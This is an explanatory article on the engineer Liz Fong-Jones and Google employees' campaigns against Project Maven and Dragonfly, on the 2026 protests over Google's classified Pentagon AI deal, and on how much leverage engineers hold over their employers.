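# Liz Fong-Jones on tech workers' power over how employers use AI

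## Who is Liz Fong-Jones, and what part did she play in the Project Maven campaign?

Liz Fong-Jones (born 1987) is a site reliability engineer who worked at Google from 2008 until early 2019 and became one of the best-known organizers among its staff. Site reliability engineers keep a company's most critical online services running and respond when something breaks. In talks and interviews, mostly in 2018 and 2019, she argued that engineers can curb harmful AI and surveillance projects at their own companies by objecting early inside the company and, if that fails, by collectively withholding their work. Her argument drew on two Google projects. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google worked on it as a contractor in 2017 and 2018. Project Dragonfly was Google's plan for a censored search engine for China, which would have blocked results on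 subjects such as human rights and democracy. The Intercept, a news site, exposed Dragonfly in August 2018, and she later joined the protests against it.

She began organizing around 2010 on smaller matters, looking for products that failed marginalized users, such as people who rely on assistive technology, and pressing for fixes. In 2011, when Google+, the company's new social network, was about to require real names, she took colleagues' objections to executives. After a public outcry, she negotiated a different policy and explained it to the staff who had complained. She had become something like an unofficial union representative. In 2016 she wrote code for the website of the Never Again pledge, whose roughly 3,000 signatories in the tech industry promised not to build databases that identify people by race, religion or national origin. After Google she joined Honeycomb, a startup whose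 software helps engineers understand large distributed systems, as its first developer advocate. She is now its field chief technology officer.

Fong-Jones's work as a site reliability engineer may partly explain her role. Site reliability engineers led much of the organizing at Google, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019). Fong-Jones told Kowitt that the job requires people to "probe for weaknesses" and to challenge colleagues who try to push something through.

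### What Google built for the Pentagon

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was software to detect and classify objects in drone video, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State. The military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, said in a talk summarized in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the work would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

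Google won its share of the work in September 2017. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) disclosed that the contract ran through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, which obscured Google's role from the public. When the news broke, a Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that the company was supplying open-source TensorFlow APIs (programming interfaces for its machine-learning software) to recognize objects in data that was not secret. According to the spokesperson, the software picked out images for a person to check and was meant for "non-offensive uses only."

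The spokesperson's description understated the work. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) drew on an internal timeline in which a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google engineers were refining its user interface with the military and working on detecting and classifying objects, with some tracking. The employees who later petitioned against Maven called it a "customized AI surveillance engine," which fits the timeline better than the spokesperson's description does.

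The staff worried that Maven would help the military decide where to strike, even if a person made the decision. Analysts study drone footage partly to inform those decisions, and the tool would help them find vehicles and people faster. Nobody at the Pentagon was proposing to let the software choose whom to kill, and Cukor said that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon. But the Pentagon had announced in 2017 that analysts had used Maven for strikes on the Islamic State in the Middle East. The announcement came months before Air Force analysts were due to start testing Google's product, so it is evidence about the programme's purpose, not about anything Google's code had done. That was enough to make Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, quit. She told Kowitt that Google was "building several steps toward killer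 drones flying around."

### From a rumour to an internal revolt

Fong-Jones first heard about Maven from a small group of engineers in August 2017, a month before Google secured the contract. One of the campaign's organizers, who spoke to the writer Ben Tarnoff under the pseudonym Kim, said that internal dissent began in September and that at least a dozen teams knew about Maven by January 2018. Employees from several groups, including cloud, AI and communications, raised objections with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and through official channels. Kim said the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed the objections.

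In February 2018, Fong-Jones wrote a post on Google's internal Google+ expressing "grave concerns" that the company might be helping the US military carry out drone strikes. Most employees outside the cloud unit had not known about the Maven contract. According to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research organization, colleagues who saw the post said it called attention to Maven, and "the circle of concern grew."

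It is less clear how much of the alarm she raised herself. Kim credits a post by a group of employees who had already tried the official channels, and Kowitt mentions a single unsanctioned post without naming its author. There may have been several posts within a few days, or these accounts may describe the same one. Either way, she helped turn a little-known contract into a company-wide argument, but she did not discover it alone.

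A separate group of engineers in the cloud division went further and refused their managers' request to build an "air gap," a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from others on a network. National security agencies value this feature. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), the engineers did not think Google should use its technology to help the government wage war. One source said that Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature; another said that the group got the feature scaled back. Sympathetic staff called the engineers the Group of Nine. Current and former employees, who declined to name the nine, described their boycott as a catalyst for the larger protests.

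Greene answered the critics on the internal network. She assured them that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons." Many of them disputed this in the comments.

### The leak

Somebody then leaked Greene's reply to The Intercept, and a journalist there asked Fong-Jones for comment. Despite her reputation as a rebel, she offered to help management catch the leaker, according to WIRED magazine. She feared that executives who saw their internal arguments in the press would feel cornered, which presumably meant they would stop listening.

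Fong-Jones had previously distinguished between discussing working conditions and leaking product information. In January 2018 she and 14 other current and former employees talked to WIRED about the harassment of diversity advocates at Google. Members of the group told their colleagues that labour law protected such talk because it concerned working conditions, but that leaking product information remained off limits. Fong-Jones told Kowitt that product leaks give management a strong justification for sharing less with employees. When a Fast Company reporter asked her about Maven in 2018, she declined to discuss it, saying that talking about product decisions could get her fired.

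Greene's conduct lends some support to Fong-Jones's view of the leak. Greene had wrongly told staff that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million, and she did not correct the figure for months. In an internal email in June, which Bloomberg obtained, she explained that "in the current climate of leaks" a correction would itself have leaked and started another round of press coverage.

But disclosures in the press also helped the campaign. In April the news site Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work with the military and part of Google's push for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. Kim said the article landed "like a bombshell" inside the company. The Intercept published Google's internal emails about Maven's value on 31 May, and Google gave way the next morning. Executives may have made the decision earlier, so the timing does not prove that the emails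 forced it. Still, they did retreat while under public pressure, and Fong-Jones had feared they would not.

### The petition and the resignations

Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, circulated the petition that became the centre of the campaign. Kim says that the employees behind the original internal post helped to assemble it. The petition was addressed to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories asked him to cancel Maven immediately and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In the full text, included in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, they replied to Greene that her assurances ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications," and that once the military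 had the technology it could easily use it for the rest. They also rejected the defence that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too.

By Kim's account, the petition drew about a hundred signatures on the first night and a thousand within a day. At an all-hands meeting that followed in March, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice employees had beyond the question session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask the question was the voice she had. Kim recalls the petition gaining another thousand signatures the next day.

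Published signature totals vary mainly because reporters counted at different times. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100 in early April. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 in May, and Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000. Bloomberg calculated that 4,000 signatures represented roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff, so the final figure was about 6 per cent. According to a news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, Google's spokesman played the number down by saying that most people had signed before the company could explain itself. That may have been true in early April, but well over a thousand more people signed after he said it, while Greene and other executives held meetings to explain the project.

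The number of resignations is less certain. Gizmodo, whose reporters spoke to several of those leaving, counted about a dozen in May, and The Intercept (2018) wrote of "nearly a dozen" on 1 June. Tarnoff writes "dozens" in the introduction to the interview with Kim but gives no basis for it. About a dozen is the safer figure for the campaign itself, though others may have left afterwards. Some of those who resigned gave reasons besides drones, telling Gizmodo that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to hear objections.

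The best evidence of the deal's value is a September 2017 email from Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team, which The Intercept published. She put the deal at $25 million to $30 million in total, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Greene later conceded that $9 million was not the right number. Press reports also say that Google expected $250 million a year. Black wrote that as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year," which could mean the Pentagon's spending on all of Maven, not just Google's share. The $15 million figure is solid, but the $250 million is best read as a sign of the potential Google's sales staff saw in the programme.

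Fong-Jones's documented role was narrower than in some later press accounts, which give her and Whittaker joint credit for the whole campaign. She warned colleagues early and in writing, and her standing inside the company probably helped the warning spread. Whittaker and others turned the alarm into a petition. Employees in offices from Seattle to Zurich kept the campaign going by tracking resignations, making mocking memes and asking executives about Maven at every weekly all-hands meeting.

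### What Google conceded

Greene told cloud staff at a meeting on 1 June 2018 that Google would not renew the contract. She gave the backlash as the reason, according to a Gizmodo report summarized in The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane also reported, in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (2018), that the company hoped to prevent a rebellion. Pichai gave a different explanation later that year. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, adding that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. The two explanations are compatible, since the early objectors included people from Google's AI research groups, according to Kim.

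A week later Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Greene had promised them in April, when she told staff she was sorry that the company had signed the Maven contract without such guidelines (Fortune, 2018).

This was about half of what the petition's signatories had asked for. They wanted Google to cancel Maven at once, but it worked on the project until the contract ran out in March 2019. Google also rejected a ban on all warfare technology and kept the right to sell to the military, including AI that was not a weapon. The principles did contribute to Google's decision to drop its bid for JEDI later in 2018. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, Google dropped the bid partly because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit them, although it also lacked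 the necessary security clearances.

Google was still the judge of its own rules. In early 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology firm was taking over the Maven work and would run part of it on Google's basic cloud service. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. Employees also had no say over how long the rules would last. Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

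## Why did she think engineers had power over their employer, and do they still?

Fong-Jones explained engineers' power mainly in terms of money. "Engineering is regarded as a profit center for the company," she told Fast Company in 2018, meaning a part of the business that managers credit with earning money. "We're expensive to replace, and that's where a lot of our power comes from." Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

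1. Engineers build and run the products that earn the company's profit.
2. Replacing them is expensive.
3. If enough of them stopped work or left, the company would lose more than it would by dropping one contested project.
4. Managers believe that enough of them really would do it.
5. So managers drop the project.

In that interview Fong-Jones stated only the points about profit and replacement. The other steps are needed to show that engineers have leverage, meaning that they can change an employer's decision because losing their work or goodwill would hurt the company. Those steps are also the most open to challenge. A company can have very expensive engineers and still ignore them if it thinks they are bluffing, or if the project is worth more than they are. But the argument doesn't need executives to agree that a project is wrong. They only have to conclude that the company would lose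 more by alienating its engineers than by dropping the project.

She also told BuzzFeed News in August 2018 that when people see workers organize successfully, they become more likely to try it at their own companies. She gave some of the credit to Coworker.org, which ran workshops on legal rights for Bay Area tech workers, and to the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour advocacy group. If she was right, each win should strengthen workers' next threat, because an employer cannot easily hire replacements from rivals whose staff object to the same work.

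Events that summer fit her claim. Workers at Microsoft and Salesforce petitioned against contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency, and workers at Amazon demanded that the company stop marketing face recognition to police. The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift* described these actions as offshoots of the Google revolt. But workers also objected to immigration policy itself, so some of this might have happened without Maven. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) later catalogued 150 collective actions in the industry.

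Tech workers have organized more recently without a victory to copy, and grievances seem to motivate them at least as well as success does. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, reports that over 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI. More than 600 laid-off Oracle workers wrote jointly to the company, and staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, voted in May to unionize in Britain.

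### Asking for a statement and asking for revenue

In June 2018 WIRED asked Fong-Jones how the new protests differed from those of 2017, when tech employees had pressed their chief executives to leave President Trump's advisory council and oppose his travel ban. "One is about the politics, the other is about the core business," she said. She described the core business as what a company is or isn't in the business of doing.

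The second kind of request is harder to win because it costs the company more. An executive can sign a statement on immigration without losing a particular customer. Cancelling a contract means giving up its revenue, and the customer may hesitate to rely on the company again. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a research scientist who resigned over Google's later Pentagon deal, quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after staff protests. A former official told the paper they worried Google could bow out again. The Maven campaign was therefore still hurting Google's standing with the Pentagon eight years later. That is evidence that the protest had force, but it also gave Google's management a reason not to give way a second time.

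### A worked example

To illustrate the argument, suppose a contract is worth V to the company, N engineers will leave unless it is dropped, and each costs R to replace, counting recruitment, pay and the work lost while the post is empty. The company loses more by keeping the contract than by dropping it when N × R is greater than V, which means when more than V / R engineers would leave.

V can be $15 million, Google's share of Maven, or $200 million. The larger figure is the value of the Pentagon contract that Google amended in 2026 to allow classified use, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

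| Contract value (V) | Assumed cost of replacing one engineer (R) | Engineers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $500,000 | 30 |
| $15 million | $200,000 | 75 |
| $200 million | $500,000 | 400 |
| $200 million | $200,000 | 1,000 |

In the top row, 30 engineers are enough, less than 1 per cent of the nearly 5,000 people who signed the Maven petition. In the bottom row it takes 1,000, more than the number who first signed the equivalent letter in 2026.

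Managers will also discount a threat they doubt. If they expect only one in ten of those threatening to leave to do so, 300 people would have to make the threat instead of 30, and 10,000 instead of 1,000. At $500,000 each, the dozen or so resignations over Maven in 2018 would have cost Google $6 million, well short of the contract's value. On these numbers, the resignations mattered mostly as a sign that more people might follow.

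The example overstates the company's loss from cancelling because it treats all of the contract's revenue as profit. The $200 million also includes unclassified work, which the protesters of 2026 weren't asking Google to drop. But the example also leaves out later contracts. A company that wants more work from the same customer stands to lose much more than the contract in dispute, and The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts the market for classified AI in the tens of billions of dollars.

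### The letter of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Google was negotiating to put Gemini, its main AI model, on the military's classified networks. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories objected to all classified work because Google would not be able to see how the military used the model. They also wanted full disclosure of current military contracts and a standing ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

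Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose," and Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The agreement does say the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts cited by Beatrice Nolan in Fortune said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

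Google defended the deal as ordinary and responsible. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to be one of many firms supporting national security, in areas "like logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance." The spokesperson said Google was offering its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" and still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The contract doesn't limit the Pentagon to the listed uses, most of which are hard to object to. The industry standard was also new, as OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms only that year.

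The letter put less pressure on Google than the threat to stop work in Fong-Jones's argument. Its signatories made a request, and there is no public evidence that any large group threatened to stop work. Staff had also spoken up earlier. By Turner's account, about 250 people at DeepMind and in Google's research division signed a petition on the subject within a day or two in late February. They addressed it to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who Turner hoped would tell Pichai that he could not stay if Google signed the contract. Dean publicly backed Anthropic, an AI company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, by signing a legal brief in its support. Turner guesses, reasonably, that Dean never threatened to leave, because Google's contract has no binding limits. The events of April 2026 therefore show that two months of effort by motivated employees failed to produce a credible threat,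 but not what such a threat would have achieved.

### Layoffs, automation and the price of an engineer

Laura Nolan, the engineer who had quit over Maven, gave Beatrice Nolan several reasons this had become harder. Layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees' position. Companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it might even replace engineers. Tech staff had never been well organized, because employers had treated them well. After Maven, she said, Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network where Fong-Jones had posted her warning, so "it is harder to organize internally now."

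She no longer works there, but a current DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously, supported parts of her account. The researcher said that some colleagues didn't know about the letter because Google had said nothing internally about the deal. The researcher also said that automation was shrinking headcounts and making pushback harder. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, signed the letter and resigned over the contract in October, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She told Bloomberg that management had mainly responded by asking staff to trust it to sign good contracts.

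The fear for jobs is easy to document. More than 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for guaranteed severance, voluntary buyouts and changes to performance reviews, according to NDTV's *Amid Google's AI Push, 4,500 Employees Write To Sundar Pichai Over Layoffs*. The Alphabet Workers Union, which ran the campaign, has since added a demand aimed partly at visa holders, for whom losing a job is especially serious. The petition drew about seven times as many signatures as the April letter did at first. It supports what Laura Nolan said about layoffs but complicates her point about communication, because Google staff can evidently still collect thousands of names, though job security is a safer cause than military policy and affects everyone.

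The evidence on AI-written code is thinner. Laura Nolan described what companies hope for and the DeepMind researcher described an industry-wide trend, but neither gave a figure for how many engineers Google could now do without. If AI lets the remaining staff cover for someone who leaves, R in the worked example falls and the threat weakens. But an engineer who directs a lot of automated work may be harder to lose than one who wrote a small part of it by hand. Which effect is larger probably depends on the engineer.

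Turner thought so too. He judged that Google "would not care about 100 random research engineers quitting," because a few people who are hard to replace drive the field. Ten of them might be enough, or even one. There is some support for this in what Google has paid to get one researcher back. In 2024 it rehired Noam Shazeer, who had left to found a startup, in a deal that included a reported $2.7 billion payment to license the startup's technology, according to Fortune (2026). The payment covered more than his labour, but it was more than 13 times the value of the $200 million Pentagon contract. By June 2026 Shazeer was leaving again, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper was going to Anthropic.

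So a few researchers are probably more "expensive to replace" than ever, while the thousands of engineers Fong-Jones was organizing are probably less so. Leverage that depends on a few people is also fragile. Turner points out that Pichai wouldn't need to persuade all of them. He could offer the most senior ones a retention bonus of, say, $15 million, and once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. Buying off three people would cost $45 million, far less than the contract is worth.

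Two other changes since 2018 have little to do with the labour market. Maven and the air gap that the Group of Nine refused to build both needed custom work, which particular teams could withhold. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so the people who improve it for students and programmers also improve it for the Pentagon, and an engineer who wants no part in military work may have to stop working on the company's main product. Refusing the Pentagon has also become riskier for the employer. After Anthropic insisted on limits covering mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Google's management had to weigh the risk of similar treatment along with the lost revenue, and no plausible number of resignations from the April signatories would clearly have outweighed that risk.

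### Should engineers have this power?

Even if engineers can still force a company to change course, there is a serious argument that they shouldn't do so over military work. Google's engineers are unelected, while voters choose governments, which answer to courts and legislatures for how they use force. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon made a similar argument against Anthropic, saying that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime or in preparing for war. The argument is stronger against a few hundred employees, who don't speak for their company. Only a small minority of Google's staff signed the Maven petition, yet the campaign ended the company's part in a programme that an elected government had chosen.

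The signatories of the April letter answered that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military*, 2026). This explains why engineers should speak up, but not why their judgement should prevail. Turner has a better reply to a related defence from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who says that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out. Turner argues that a company can help democracies without accepting every term they ask for, because it can supply a democratic government for some purposes and decline others.

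The best reply is that deferring to elected governments makes most sense where a legislature has considered a question and settled it, and US lawmakers mostly haven't done so on AI surveillance. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans, even though several laws would seem to forbid that. "We just don't have the laws or the regulations," the DeepMind researcher told her. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore leaves officials to decide questions legislators have never voted on. This reply comes from Google staff and legal experts in 2026, not from Fong-Jones, whose 2018 comments on leverage were about employees' power over their company.

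A gap in the law is a reason for Congress to act, and it does little to justify the Maven petitioners' broader demand that Google stay out of war entirely. Still, engineers who refuse to build something don't stop a government from getting it elsewhere. Palantir took over the Maven work after Google left, and the programme grew. As long as other suppliers are willing, a refusal at one company is closer to conscientious objection than to a veto. That defence would weaken if organizing spread through the industry as Fong-Jones hoped, because if a government could find no willing supplier, engineers would have made the decision for it.

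## When did she think workers should go public, strike or resign?

Fong-Jones's statements from 2018 and early 2019 imply an order of escalation, though she didn't present it as a set of rules. Workers should first warn managers privately, while a product is still being developed. If managers ignore the warnings, workers should petition with their colleagues. Going to the press comes next, and striking or resigning comes last.

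Fong-Jones told an audience of software developers that "ethics crises are a process failure." Reuters quoted the line in July 2018, in a story that also ran as The Christian Science Monitor's *Silicon Valley employees increasingly push companies on ethics* (2018). Many of her colleagues also said they would rather be heard inside the company and earlier in a product's development. In August she wrote to a WIRED reporter that "making it into the news is a failure mode that indicates management intransigence." Engineers use "failure mode" for a particular way a system can break. On this view, a public row over a product means the company missed an earlier chance to catch the problem.

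This order also makes practical sense. A design is easier to change before launch, and executives can back down in private without looking weak. When somebody leaked the argument over Maven, Fong-Jones worried that executives would find it harder to back down without looking weak.

### The warning about real names

The dispute over Google+ shows why she put internal objection first and how easily it can fail. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), she belonged for nearly a decade to a select group of workers whom executives sometimes invited to explain employees' concerns. She and other representatives drafted a petition arguing that a real-name rule would endanger vulnerable users, including LGBTQ people. The newspaper dates the petition to 2010, the year before Google+ opened.

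In February 2019 she told Amanda Weston of Cheddar, a news outlet, that hundreds of colleagues had helped compile arguments against the rule and thousands had signed a petition. They worried about transgender people who couldn't afford to change their legal names, and about teachers and therapists who need to keep their private lives out of search results. Executives went ahead anyway. By her account, they thought they knew what was best for the product and put growth ahead of these users.

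The public outcry that followed got Google to change its policy on names, which the petition had failed to do. The company began allowing verified pseudonyms in January 2012. In July 2014 it dropped all restrictions on names and apologized for "unnecessarily difficult experiences," as *Google+ abandons need to use real names* (2014) reported.

The staff were right, and Google could have avoided three years of trouble by listening to them. But a petition with thousands of names didn't stop the launch, even though Fong-Jones had access to executives that most employees lacked. Smollett (2011), another site reliability engineer, describes the same dispute in *Becoming an Ex-Googler (and an Ex-Ex-Googler)*. Smollett had ideas but no confidence that anyone would hear them, resolved to quit if the rule was still in place at the end of the month, and then quit when it was. Google's concessions on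 names were one reason Smollett came back in 2012.

Patrick Ball, a researcher who advises human rights groups, told Reuters that the heads of listed companies need "an obviously countervailing force" before they can turn down easy business. He gave staff resignations and embarrassing publicity as examples. If he is right, quiet objection can fail even when executives are sympathetic, and private warnings work best when managers know that public ones may follow.

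### What the law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects US employees from retaliation when they act together over pay and working conditions. Lawyers call such action "protected concerted activity". In October 2017 Fong-Jones arranged for Coworker.org to train her colleagues in their rights. Google's culture of secrecy had led them to think they could not talk to the press at all, but they learned that the law gave them some right to.

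Workers have weaker legal protection when they protest over products. Harassment by colleagues is plainly a working condition, whereas a contract to analyse drone footage looks more like a business decision. Employees can argue that what they are told to build is part of their working conditions, but relying on that argument is risky. This is why Fong-Jones could speak openly about harassment and diversity in 2018 while refusing to discuss Maven with Fast Company.

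On 27 November 2018 she took the risk she had avoided over Maven and signed an open letter against Dragonfly with her name and job title. More than 600 employees signed within days. According to *How Googlers organized against the company's China plans* (2018), labour law gave them some protection, but retaliation was still a real danger. Other employees signed an unpublished counter-letter defending the project. Nearly 1,000 people signed one letter or the other, so Dragonfly probably had a few hundred declared supporters on the staff.

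The law had not changed since the Maven campaign, but her situation was different. The press had been covering Dragonfly since August, so she wasn't revealing a secret by opposing it. Four weeks earlier, about 20,000 employees had joined the Google Walkout, a protest over sexual misconduct and related grievances, which made her less alone in dissenting publicly. She was also pledging to quit unless Google made certain reforms, so the threat of being fired mattered less to her.

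### Why early warning failed over Dragonfly

Employees can't object early to a project they don't know about. Managers briefed only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff on Dragonfly, a planned search app for China, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Senior executives often avoided taking notes, and had some engineers warned that they could lose their jobs for discussing the project with colleagues outside it. The app would block thousands of words and phrases, link people's searches to their phone numbers and track their location. It would depend on a Chinese partner's data centres, where the authorities could easily access the records.

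Google's pre-launch review, in which legal, privacy and security staff check every new product, should have caught this. In January 2017, Yonatan Zunger, one of the company's leading engineers, was given the privacy review of Dragonfly. He warned executives that people in China could face interrogation or detention for what they searched for. Zunger said that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. When Beaumont heard that the reviewers planned to check whether hackers could break in and whether users would control their own data, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

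The reviewers, six to eight people, carried on and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that Google would have to operate as part of the Communist Party's system of policing and surveillance, and would find it hard or impossible to resist government requests or even to tell users how the authorities might use their data. Zunger meant to present these findings to Pichai, but nobody told Zunger or the security team about the meeting, which took place without them in June 2017. He left Google for a startup that year.

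Three other people who had worked on Dragonfly supported Zunger's account. Google replied that "privacy reviews are non-negotiable and we never short-circuit the process," according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund*. *A looming strike over Project Dragonfly is putting new pressure on Google* (2018) reported that Heather Adkins, Google's director of security and privacy, said she had not been sidelined. Her denial deserves some weight, but she was speaking about her own treatment, not the treatment Zunger said he had received.

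Most employees learned about Dragonfly from the news in August 2018. As many as 1,400 then signed a letter complaining that they lacked "the information required to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work (Meyer, 2018, *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine*). They pointed out that Google had continued the project in secret even after publishing its AI Principles, and asked for more openness and a say in such decisions.

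Jack Poulson, a research scientist, worked on improving Google's search systems. Google could have built his work into the prototype without his knowledge, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Poulson spent a month asking managers about the company's "ethical red lines" and then resigned. He wrote in The Intercept (2018) that he had not intended to speak to the press until he read an interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that forms of censorship exist "virtually everywhere around the world." He went public and later set out his objections in a letter to a Senate committee. At the hearing that followed, Senator Ted Cruz pressed Google's chief privacy officer about the project but learned little from him.

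Fong-Jones told Weston she was most pained that the person who exposed Dragonfly had gone to the press first, because that person "didn't feel safe whistleblowing internally." She had offered to help catch whoever leaked the Maven dispute, but this time she blamed the company. She wanted employees to object internally before going to the press, which is only reasonable if managers let them do so safely.

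Dragonfly is still an awkward case for her view. Zunger objected early, through the proper channel and with a written report, but the project continued for more than a year after he left. It ran into serious trouble only when somebody skipped the earlier steps and talked to a journalist.

### A red line about process

On 29 November 2018, the day The Intercept published Zunger's account, Fong-Jones asked her colleagues on Twitter to think about what they would do if "an executive overrode a S&P launch bit," meaning the formal approval of the security and privacy teams. Either that or a report from members of those teams that someone had coerced them into approving the product would cross a "red line" and be grounds for a walkout. If the reviewers "aren't allowed to do their jobs," she wrote in a tweet quoted by The Register (2018), that was another sign that she should resign on 1 February.

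Fong-Jones was reacting within hours to allegations she couldn't check. In a tweet reproduced by Boing Boing (2018), she declined to vouch for the story's authenticity, but said she had negotiated opposite Zunger dozens of times and believed that "his ethical backbone is ironclad."

Two days earlier, she had signed *We are Google employees. Google must drop Dragonfly* (2018), whose signatories joined Amnesty International in demanding that Google cancel the project, not just review it properly. They objected to technology that helps the powerful oppress the vulnerable "wherever they may be," which a privacy review could not fix. Taken literally, her strike condition would have allowed Google to launch a censored search engine as long as the reviewers had freely approved it.

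Wanting a project cancelled is consistent with saving a strike for a narrower demand. Striking is much riskier than signing a letter, so a strike needs a cause that more people will take risks for. Employees who disagreed about working in China could agree that executives shouldn't overrule the privacy team. Google called the reviews non-negotiable, so strikers would only have been asking it to do what it had said. Managers also had an obvious way to avoid the strike, which a demand for a general change of values wouldn't have given them.

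Fong-Jones had already helped people commit in advance when she worked on the Never Again pledge against discriminatory databases. Her code made it easier to verify signatories' identities, which made their promise harder to dismiss. The pledge dealt with what each person would refuse to build, but over Dragonfly she was asking colleagues, including those who had nothing to do with the project, to consider stopping work together.

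The condition's weak point was that privacy and censorship are different problems. If engineers had removed the phone numbers and location tracking, Dragonfly might have passed a privacy review and still hidden results about human rights. An honest review would probably have blocked the version Zunger saw, which he said he could not have approved "in good conscience." The condition also depended on reviewers speaking up in time. One source told The Intercept that Beaumont's ideal was for most people to find out about Dragonfly on the day it launched, and by then a strike would have been too late to prevent it.

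### From a strike fund to the Solidarity Fund

A threat to strike is more believable if workers can afford to strike. In the same thread Fong-Jones proposed a strike fund and a second fund to support people who resigned together, and offered to match the first $100,000. Her colleagues pledged that much in about three hours. In an early count, 19 current and two former employees had pledged $115,000, or about $5,500 each. Pledges soon reached $125,000 from 23 people, not counting her own $100,000, and by 3 December the fund stood at about $250,000.

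None of these pledges was binding. She said she would consult lawyers and experienced labour organizers before setting anything up, and called on the Tech Workers Coalition to create a nonprofit to hold the money. Only twenty-three people had offered money when reporters counted, compared with as many as 1,400 who had signed the August letter, but they had been able to pledge for just a few hours.

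She wanted the fund "especially to provide cover to folks on H1B visas." An H-1B visa ties a foreign worker to an employer, so a striker who loses the job may have to leave the country. A fund could help these workers with rent and lawyers, but it couldn't give them the right to stay. Another contributor, the engineer Irene Knapp, said that everyone's risks were different and that those who could make it easier for others had a duty to do so.

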